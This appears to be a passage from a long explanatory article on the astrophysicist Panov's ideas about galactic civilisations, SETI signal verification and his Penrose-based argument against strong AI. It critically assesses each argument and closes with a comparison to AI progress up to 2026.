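| Chance of suitable conditions | Zero at half the Sun's mass, rising to 1 at twice its mass | Guess |
| Time from star to civilisation | About 5 billion years, with two alternatives | Guess, close to Earth's history |
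| Lifetime without contact | 1,000 years | Guess |
| Initial range | 400 light-years | Calculation that assumes beam antennas |
| Effect of contact | k starts at 0.001 a year and falls at high q | Guess |

The threshold is very hard to reach. Panov puts the number of Earth-type planets in habitable zones at 10 billion or more. Ten billion planets over the disc's 12 billion years is less than one new planet a year, so even if every planet produced one civilisation, the average birth rate would be below 1.35 a year. The Galaxy could still reach the threshold if it has many more such planets, if civilisations arose in a wave, or if they last longer or communicate farther than the model assumes. Panov also noted that the change could begin in a region where civilisations happen to be close together.

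The feedback follows from the equations, but much of the result comes from the choice to model extrovert civilisations. If contact more often shortened civilisations' lives, through conflict or cultural collapse, similar equations could produce a quiet Galaxy.

### What survivors would be like

Panov also had a reason to expect extrovert civilisations, based on Nazaretyan's idea that a society must restrain its technology or perish. In *Post-singular Evolution and Post-singular Civilizations*, Panov reasons that any civilisation that survives its singularity must have found ways to deter aggression, limit consumption, put planetary interests above those of states and companies, and make care for nature almost instinctive. He calls this "humanism", in a broad sense that includes laws and punishments as well as moral beliefs. He does not know whether humanity will develop it in time.

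He then argues that the restraint would extend to the rest of the cosmos, an attitude he calls exo-humanism. In his view, a society that is humane towards its own members could not be "primitively aggressive" towards others. He takes his evidence from spaceflight. Engineers sterilise Mars probes in case the planet has life, and in 2003 NASA destroyed the Galileo spacecraft in Jupiter's atmosphere to keep it from contaminating the moon Europa. When NASA planned to strike a comet in the Deep Impact mission, some astronomers objected, and a Russian woman unsuccessfully sued the agency for moral damages in a Moscow court.

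This is one of the weakest steps in the argument. Survival favours restraint towards those who can hurt you or whom you depend on, and a civilisation hundreds of light-years away fits neither description. States with orderly laws at home have often been brutal in their colonies. A civilisation might also survive through surveillance and harsh punishment, which Panov's broad definition allows, without becoming kind to anyone. Even sterilising the probes serves our own interests, because contamination from Earth would ruin the search for native life.

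His case against rapid expansion into space is stronger, at least for the period of crisis. A civilisation has only a few decades of advanced technology before the singularity, which is too little time to move its industry or much of its population off the planet. Panov recalls forecasts from the 1970s of an orbital station for up to 100 people soon after 1985, and of a solar power station weighing 9,570 tonnes. Neither was close to completion when he wrote. He concludes that survivors must first learn to live on the resources of their own planet, and that exo-humanism might later make them reluctant to rebuild other worlds. The argument about time does not cover what they might do over the next million years, and Panov concedes that it is difficult to forecast that far ahead.

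### The information crisis

Panov argues that a civilisation that stays at home and stops growing will eventually face a crisis in science. He took the term "information crisis" from the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, who pointed out in the 1960s that science was doubling in size every 10 to 15 years and could not keep doing so. Lem expected the growth to end between 1990 and 2030.

Panov's main concern is cost. Easy problems get solved first, so each new discovery requires larger teams and more expensive equipment, while a stable civilisation can spend only a fixed amount. He cites the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant American particle accelerator that Congress cancelled in 1993. As discoveries become rarer, the public loses interest and governments cut funding, which makes discoveries rarer still. Ethical objections, such as those to human cloning, prevent other research. Panov sees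 no serious grounds for thinking that there is nothing left to discover, but he fears that this belief could do damage if it became widespread.

Science would survive in a smaller role, much as religion and philosophy did when science became the leading way of gaining knowledge. The danger is that nothing would replace it, and Panov accepts, as a hypothesis, that a civilisation with no way left to learn would end.

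All this requires the cost of discoveries to rise faster than new methods reduce it. Panov thinks computer simulation will not reverse the trend, but a large enough gain from automating research would. He also accepts that some civilisations might respond to the crisis with artificial intelligence, though he doubts that machines can surpass humanity in every respect.

### The galactic cultural field

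Messages from other civilisations offer another way out. They would give scholars something new to study for thousands of years, and even one message would show that a civilisation can survive. Panov thinks they would also relieve the feeling of being shut in on one planet. He expects a civilisation to spend heavily on the search only when most of its people can see the crisis, and he thinks humanity is still far from that point.

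Someone must also transmit, and Panov expects exo-humanistic civilisations to do so for the benefit of others. He expects them to relay whatever they have received as well, including the records of civilisations that have died out. If at least one recipient passes on each message, information can outlive its authors indefinitely, and a single transmission might carry the histories of millions of civilisations. Panov calls this shared store the galactic cultural field. It does not require two-way conversation. Because no civilisation could relay everything, each would select what it found most valuable, and the field would evolve through this selection.

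He expects most of the content to be history, art, literature, religion and the biology of other worlds, because any civilisation able to receive it would already know much the same physics and mathematics. Philip Morrison, who helped found modern SETI, suggested something similar in 1971, arguing that a society can solve scientific problems more easily for itself than by studying messages.

Understanding such material would be hard. The Soviet researcher B. N. Panovkin had argued that no algorithm can match the concepts of two alien cultures. Panov accepts this but replies that people can guess at a meaning, test the guess against other parts of the message, and revise it. This resembles ordinary science, except that readers could often check whether they had understood a statement but not whether it was true. He calls it exo-science and admits that it would involve an element of belief.

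The cultural field depends on benevolence more than Panov's argument can justify. A civilisation can learn by listening, but it learns nothing from transmitting unless somebody replies, perhaps centuries later. If every civilisation reasons this way, all will listen and none will transmit. Panov appeals to a moral imperative to transmit, which each civilisation follows in the hope that others will do the same. The entire cultural field therefore depends on the doubtful inference that a civilisation that shows restraint at home will also be kind to others.

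### Why the sky is silent

The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why, if intelligent life is common, we see no sign of it. Panov argues that stay-at-home civilisations have little energy to spare, so they send narrow beams at individual stars instead of building beacons that shine in all directions. Even in a Galaxy full of messages, observers would detect nothing unless they were in the path of a beam and had a telescope pointed at its source.

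Panov's slides give figures for how hard this makes the search. Sending continuous one-megawatt beams to a million stars would require a terawatt of power, and he thinks a civilisation should target a billion stars. With one terawatt, it could illuminate each of those stars for only a thousandth of the time. To have an appreciable chance of success, astronomers would have to monitor about a million stars continuously, with large telescopes and at all reasonable frequencies. Panov considers this impractical and would rather wait until telescopes can pick out promising planets.

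Past searches do little to contradict him. Soviet surveys in the early 1970s covered the whole sky, but within about 3,300 light-years they ruled out only frequently repeating beacons that radiate in all directions and release more than 1.5 × 10²⁶ joules per pulse, equal to 200,000 years of humanity's energy use. He concludes that we can infer nothing about type I civilisations from these results.

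Shklovsky had raised a harder problem in 1978. If at least some civilisations expand, they could settle the Galaxy in about 10 million years, less than a thousandth of its disc's age, and their works should be visible. Narrow beams explain why astronomers don't detect signals from civilisations that stay at home, but not why they see no works of expanding ones, when a single expanding civilisation might be enough to fill the Galaxy with them. In Panov's model, the era of contact starts at a birth rate of 1.35 civilisations a year, which would produce more than a billion every billion years. To explain the lack of visible works, almost none of these civilisations could ever choose to expand.

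Panov allows for exceptions. Two civilisations in a star cluster might meet early and take up large-scale engineering, and the cultural field might be an "incubator" for super-civilisations. He therefore recommends searching for both faint beams and gigantic structures. This is a sensible way to plan observations, but the exceptions raise Shklovsky's question again. Panov's theory explains the silence only if such exceptions are extremely rare, short-lived or hard to see, and he has not shown that they are.

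In an article listed by Sociostudies, Panov and Felix Filatov also ask whether odd patterns of information in the genetic code arose by chance or are artificial. The genetic code is the set of rules by which cells translate three-letter sequences of DNA into the building blocks of proteins. If someone had designed it, every cell on Earth would carry evidence of another intelligence. Strange patterns alone could not establish design, because chemistry and natural selection can also create order, and examining enough properties of the code will turn up some striking coincidences. A pattern that researchers had predicted before they looked would be much better evidence.

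### Checking a candidate signal

Panov became more widely known in August 2016 through a possible signal from the direction of HD 164595, a star 94 light-years away. The RATAN-600 radio telescope had recorded it in May 2015 at a wavelength of 2.7 centimetres, and Centauri Dreams' *An Interesting SETI Candidate in Hercules* (2016) named Panov as the contact for the team's announcement. Within days the SETI Institute in California said the signal was probably not from a civilisation, though its astronomers took another look, according to Reuters' *Curious radio signal stirs talk of extraterrestrials* (2016).

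In an interview that Gazeta.Ru published on 6 November 2026, Panov explained how astronomers check such candidates. They look mainly at centimetre radio waves for a signal concentrated in a very narrow band of frequencies, since this stands out best from cosmic noise. A Fourier transform, which separates a mixture of waves into its component frequencies, shows such a signal as a thin peak. The peak should drift slowly in frequency, because the motions of the Earth and the source change their relative speed. Finally, astronomers point the telescope alternately at the star and slightly away from it. A real signal disappears whenever the telescope points away. The American-led Breakthrough Listen project alternates every five minutes for half an hour.

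Frequency drift helped cast doubt on a candidate signal from 2003, which the SETI@home project found at 1,420 megahertz in data from the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico. The signal drifted so fast that its source would have had to be on a planet spinning about 40 times faster than the Earth. More strangely, Panov notes, it started at the same frequency each time it reappeared, although a drifting signal should turn up at different ones. Noise or an equipment fault would explain this more easily than a distant transmitter.

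Panov told Gazeta.Ru that these tests only filter out uninteresting signals, and that only meaningful information in a signal would show it to be artificial. Astronomers have not yet reached that stage. His standard protects against false alarms, but it might also exclude the simplest kind of beacon, a pure tone that attracts attention but contains no message.

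## His case against strong artificial intelligence

Panov came to artificial intelligence (AI) by asking what the future of a technological civilisation might be like, the question behind his work on SETI. He first lectured on AI in about 2012. On 1 April 2013 he spoke at a round table at the Institute of Philosophy in Moscow, where the British mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose commented on the talks. Penrose's argument that no computer can match the human mind is central to Panov's case against strong AI. Panov published his case in the journal *Метафизика* in 2013 and revised the lecture in October 2018. In *Перспективы искусственного интеллекта и теорема Пенроуза. Часть I*, Panov (2018) concluded that nothing then pointed to strong AI "in any foreseeable future".

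### What counts as strong AI

Panov defines strong AI as a machine that surpasses the collective intelligence of humanity in every respect. People differ so much that surpassing some of them is easy, so he compares the machine with the best that anyone can do at each task. In 2018 he listed three things that computers had not matched: a universal ability to understand, the ability to create new understanding, and free will.

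A strong AI could improve itself without human help, leaving people unable to follow its development or predict the future. This situation is called the technological singularity. Panov warns against confusing it with the singularity of evolution, where a curve fitted to past events runs to infinity. Nothing becomes infinite in the technological singularity, so the word is only a metaphor there. He had earlier cited Vernor Vinge's forecast of a technological singularity to support his date for the singularity of evolution, and his doubts about strong AI weaken that support.

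His definition also makes his conclusion easier to defend. A proof that computers will always lack some human ability would rule out strong AI in Panov's sense. But a machine without that ability might still be better than people at designing machines, which is all that self-improvement requires, so the proof would not rule out the loss of control and predictability that worries people about strong AI.

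### Kurzweil's forecast for 2045

Panov argued mainly against Ray Kurzweil, who expected the technological singularity in about 2045. As Panov describes the forecast, Kurzweil estimated the speed of the human brain, multiplied it by ten billion people, and worked out when a $1,000 computer would be as fast as all of them together. Kurzweil assumed that computing power would keep doubling every 1.5 to 2 years and that strong AI would follow once computers were powerful enough.

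Panov replied that fast hardware is no use to people who don't know what program to run on it. Iosif Shklovsky had made the same mistake when he predicted, in a passage that Panov's slides date to 1975, that machines would clearly surpass the human mind after their performance had improved by a few tens of thousands of times. By 2018 performance had improved about 10 billion times, and Panov asked where those machines were.

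He cited several kinds of software that had hardly become more intelligent. Maxima, one of the best programs for algebra, dated from 1972. Microsoft Word had run on Windows since 1989, but there were still no robot secretaries. Machine translation had barely improved since the early 1990s. A "robot scientist" called Adam had formulated and tested 20 hypotheses about the genes behind 13 enzymes, but in *Метафизика* Panov attributed such successes to well-defined searches through combinations, with the programmer supplying the creativity.

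In the early version of the lecture, Panov wrote that there were no new ideas in AI and that the existing ones could never produce strong AI. By 2018 he had added deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, to his list of methods, and said only that the methods were "possibly" insufficient in principle. He still forecast no progress towards strong AI, arguing that there had been none so far to extrapolate.

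The other route to strong AI would be to copy the brain. Panov's example was *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. The hermaphrodite has only 302 neurons, so computing power is no obstacle, and biologists have mapped and named all of them. But two decades of attempts to simulate its nervous system had reproduced little more than the movements of its body. The researchers did not know the strengths of the connections between neurons, and they also had to model the worm's body and surroundings.

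Panov argued that a person's surroundings are ultimately the whole Universe, so fully copying human thought would require either simulating the Universe or building a robot with millions of links to people and things. He even said that the Universe thinks and the brain is only its terminal. The worm is good evidence that a wiring diagram is not enough to copy a brain, but it has little bearing on AI that works in some other way.

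### How fast is the brain?

Kurzweil's estimate counts signals passing through synapses, the connections between neurons. Panov suggested that much of the brain's computing might take place inside the neurons, in microtubules, thin protein tubes that form part of a cell's internal skeleton. Each molecule of the protein, tubulin, can take two shapes, so it could in principle store one bit. Neighbouring molecules also affect each other electrically, so a microtubule might work as a cellular automaton, a grid of simple units that compute by repeatedly changing one another's state.

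| | Synapses (Kurzweil) | Microtubules (Panov) |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ |
| Units per neuron | 10³ synapses | 10⁸ tubulin molecules |
| Events per unit per second | 10² | 10⁷ |
| Operations per second, one brain | 10¹⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Operations per second, ten billion people | 10²⁶ | 10³⁶ |

If the microtubule estimate is right, one brain computes as fast as Kurzweil thought all human brains did together. Computer speed would then have to double about 33 more times, which would take another 50 to 66 years at the pace Kurzweil assumed. Panov doubted that computers would keep getting faster for that long.

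The figure of 10²⁶ is highly speculative. Penrose and the American anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff had reviewed studies that found microtubules resonating at frequencies from a few thousand to about 10 million cycles a second. Panov took the highest frequency and assumed that every tubulin molecule performs one operation per cycle. He acknowledged that nobody had shown that neurons process information that fast, or that they do so in microtubules. Vibration does not by itself amount to computation, and the same method would assign a very high computing speed to a stone, because its atoms vibrate too.

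Panov had better evidence for the more modest claim that single cells can learn. Slime moulds exposed to regular bursts of dry air began to slow down before the next burst, although they have no nervous system. In a 1971 Soviet experiment, an isolated crayfish neuron learned a response and kept it for several hours. Evolution tends to preserve useful mechanisms, so human neurons may well have similar abilities, which Kurzweil's estimate leaves out. But neither result requires a cell to perform anything like 10¹⁵ operations a second.

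### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

Panov thought Penrose had found a permanent obstacle to strong artificial intelligence, unlike the practical obstacles of software and speed, which better methods or more time might overcome. In *Перспективы искусственного интеллекта и теорема Пенроуза. Часть 2* (2018), he compared this obstacle to the laws of thermodynamics, which rule out perpetual motion machines however clever the engineer.

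The argument starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. For any consistent set of axioms that includes ordinary arithmetic, there is a meaningful statement that the axioms can neither prove nor disprove, and the proof shows how to construct it. Alan Turing's work led to a similar result for computers that can examine other programs to see whether they will ever stop, and that are sound, meaning that they give either a correct answer or none.

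Panov leaves the proof to Penrose's books, but it is short. Number all the computations that act on a single number, and let C_q(n) be computation q acting on n. Let A be a sound procedure for recognising computations that never stop, so that if A(q, n) stops, C_q(n) does not. When q and n are equal, A acts on only one number, so it must be somewhere on the list, say at position k. Then

A(k, k) = C_k(k).

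If A(k, k) stopped, C_k(k) would never stop. But they are the same computation, so neither can stop. We therefore know that C_k(k) runs forever, but A can never signal this, because it would have to stop to do so.

Penrose then applies the result to people, in steps that Panov sets out as follows.

1. Suppose that a computer has all the intellectual abilities of humanity.
2. A mathematician who understands the theorem can construct a statement that is true but that this computer cannot verify.
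3. The mathematician therefore has an ability that the computer lacks.
4. This contradicts the supposition, so no such computer can exist.

The conclusion would also cover neural networks, because they run on a fixed program that adjusts and uses their data. Panov applied the same reasoning to a single mathematician. If the mathematician's brain were a computer, it could construct its own unprovable statement and would both know and be unable to know that the statement was true. He then argued by analogy that people who are not mathematicians also have abilities beyond any computer, above all a general capacity for understanding.

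Panov credited Penrose with the step from computers to people, but the Oxford philosopher John Lucas had taken it in 1961.

### Does the argument work?

Without knowing that the computer is sound, the mathematician in step 2 knows only that the statement is true if the computer is sound. A suitable computer can prove that much about itself. Penrose's argument therefore works only if people can tell that a machine with all of humanity's mathematical abilities never makes a mistake.

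Panov's defence does not show that people could know a program's reasoning is sound. He argued that they could in principle read the program, however complicated, because a computer is a classical object whose state can be measured completely. But people can know a program completely and still miss a flaw in its reasoning. Mathematicians have worked with axioms that looked harmless and turned out to be contradictory, and a program that captured all human mathematical reasoning would be much harder to check.

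Kurzweil's reply to Gödel is therefore better than Panov allowed. Kurzweil said the brain is a computer too, so there are also truths it cannot establish. Panov thought Kurzweil had failed to take Penrose's next step. But if people cannot be certain that their own reasoning is sound, they may be in the same position as the machine, and the contradiction disappears.

Human mathematicians make mistakes, and a computer that also makes mistakes could match them. Panov answered this objection by saying that anyone who brings up faulty machines should show that such machines can solve problems a perfect machine cannot. This is the wrong test, because an AI only has to do as well as fallible humans.

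Panov insisted that Penrose had proved a theorem, which is no more an opinion than Pythagoras's theorem is. In *Метафизика* he put the argument into symbols, with P(x) meaning that the computer can reproduce the human method of reasoning x:

(∀x P(x) ⇒ ∃y ¬P(y)) ⇒ ¬∀x P(x).

In words, if having every human method would mean that the computer lacks one of them, then the computer does not have every human method. The formula is true whatever P means, but it does not establish the part in brackets, which Penrose's critics deny. In an article on a 2021 Russian symposium, Alekseev (2023) reports that the dispute over Lucas's version continues.

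Panov also thought that the formula would fail for constructivists, mathematicians who do not accept some proofs by contradiction. He conceded too much, because the formula only involves rejecting an assumption that leads to a contradiction, and constructivists accept that step.

Another weakness is that Panov treats finite automata and Turing machines as the same thing. A finite automaton has a fixed number of possible states, whereas a Turing machine, the idealised computer of the theorem, has unlimited memory. The difference matters because a finite automaton with N states, left to run without new input, must either stop or repeat a state within N steps. A large enough computer could therefore always determine whether the automaton stops.

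Panov replied that science can study reality only through idealised models. That is usually a good answer, but here the result depends on unlimited memory, which the model adds and real computers lack. Mathematicians also have limited memory, and they produce only a finite amount of work in their lives. Gödel's theorem does not prevent a finite machine from producing the same work.

Panov has a sound reply to the familiar objection that a computer could be given a program for constructing its own unprovable statements. Following Penrose, he answers that this makes a new computer with a new unprovable statement, and so on without end. He is less convincing about the suggestion that programmers could list every method mathematicians use. He says the list may be infinite because people are not finite automata, but this assumes the conclusion in dispute.

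### Where Panov departs from Penrose

If the brain does something that no computer can, there must be a physical explanation. Penrose ruled out classical physics because computers can simulate it. He also ruled out ordinary quantum physics, since a computer can store a quantum state as a list of numbers and calculate how it changes. That left undiscovered physics, which he thought might involve quantum gravity.

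Panov accepted the reasoning about classical physics but thought ordinary quantum physics might be enough. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Describing the state of 1,000 qubits takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰⁰, complex numbers. By Panov's estimate, all the ordinary matter in the observable Universe could hold only about 10⁹⁰ bits. Even with one bit in every cell of the smallest physically meaningful size, the total would be about 10¹⁷⁵. No classical computer could ever store the state, a limit he called the "cosmological horizon" of computability.

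On this view, no classical computer could in practice simulate a quantum brain, and the argument requires no new physics. Engineers might still build a quantum simulator of consciousness if they understood what to build. Panov was thus less pessimistic about AI than Penrose.

Panov's alternative, that the brain uses quantum computation, does not fit the argument that led to it. Gödel's theorem concerns what a computer could do with unlimited time and memory. Under those conditions, a classical computer can solve any problem that a quantum computer can, so the theorem limits both in the same way. Penrose's argument therefore rules out a quantum computer as well if it works, and if it fails, Panov loses his main reason for proposing the alternative.

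Panov saw part of this difficulty. He reported Penrose's objection that physical limits have no place in a mathematical proof, and in 2013 he wrote that the matter was too complex for a definite answer. He also wondered whether the unprovable statement for a real machine might be too large to construct in our Universe. That seems less serious, since the statement need not be much longer than the machine's program.

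He also concluded that if consciousness depends on unknown quantum states, nobody could upload a copy of a mind to a computer, because quantum physics does not allow anyone to copy such a state and keep the original intact. At best, engineers could transfer the mind to a carefully prepared quantum device, and the original brain would lose it.

### Dubrovsky on quantum consciousness

Most physicists doubt that the brain can support quantum computation, because heat and contact with surrounding molecules quickly destroy delicate quantum states. Panov replied that some quantum states are very robust. The two electrons in a helium atom share a quantum state up to about 25,000 degrees, and the dye fuchsin gets its colour from a quantum combination of two molecular structures at room temperature. These examples show that warmth alone need not destroy a quantum state, but each involves a single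 atom or molecule. A quantum computation in the brain would have to maintain a shared state across a great many of them.

Penrose and Hameroff proposed that microtubules do this. The philosopher David Dubrovsky was the official opponent when Hameroff presented the theory at MSU in October 2016. He objected in *Критический анализ теории сознания Пенроуза–Хамероффа. Часть 1* that the theory had gained no significant confirmation in 20 years and relied on physical theories that did not yet exist.

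His most direct evidence comes from cell biology. Dubrovsky (2017), in *Критический анализ теории сознания Пенроуза–Хамероффа. Часть 2*, points out that neurons constantly assemble, take apart and move their microtubules, with the help of enzymes and other proteins. He concludes that microtubules cannot be as isolated as the theory requires. Hameroff had argued that anaesthetics remove consciousness by disturbing quantum processes in microtubules. Dubrovsky answers that these drugs also act on many other structures, and that ordinary biochemistry explains their effects.

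These objections weaken the case for both Panov's figure of 10²⁶ and the site he favoured for quantum processes. They do not rule out the other sites he mentioned, such as channels in cell membranes, though he offered no evidence that neurons compute with quantum states there either.

Dubrovsky also holds that physically different systems can perform the same function, just as a spoken request and a gesture can carry the same message. If this applies to thought, a computer might think without any of the brain's special physics. Penrose and Panov deny that it applies to all thought, so the principle alone does not refute them. But they must then identify something the brain does that a computer cannot, and they rely on Gödel to do so.

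### The forecast and AI in 2026

Panov's evidence about translation was already out of date when he revised the lecture. Google had begun moving its translation service to neural networks in 2016. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, a type of network they tested mainly on translation. It became the basis of today's language models, which in 2026 translate fluently between the major languages and can do many other things.

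The office assistants now exist too. Microsoft added one to Word in 2023. Current models draft and summarise documents, look up information, and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, although they still make mistakes and need checking.

Mathematics is the most important test because Panov thought human superiority there was a proven fact. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. The Olympiad requires written proofs, which are hard to dismiss as the well-defined searches through combinations that Panov had in mind. By late 2026, AI had also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

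Panov was right that the advance would need new software, not just faster machines. But the software came from neural networks, which he had listed among the methods that might never be enough, and training them took enormous computing power. He was also wrong that the field was stagnating, and he had extrapolated zero progress from that belief.

The new proofs do not refute the argument from Gödel, which would allow a computer to prove any number of famous theorems as long as it could not prove one specially constructed statement. The argument's weakness is still the assumption about soundness, which AI achievements cannot settle. But the new proofs do undermine Panov's extension of the argument to creativity in general. In 2013 he quoted the Strugatsky brothers, the Soviet science fiction writers, as saying that fundamental ideas do not hang at the ends of logical chains, and he added that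 machines can only move along such chains. Whether or not that is true, machines running on classical hardware can now solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

In 2013 Panov judged that strong AI was very unlikely in the coming decades. He could still prove correct, since AI has not surpassed humanity in every respect. No statement by him on AI from 2022 or later has been found, so his current view is unknown.
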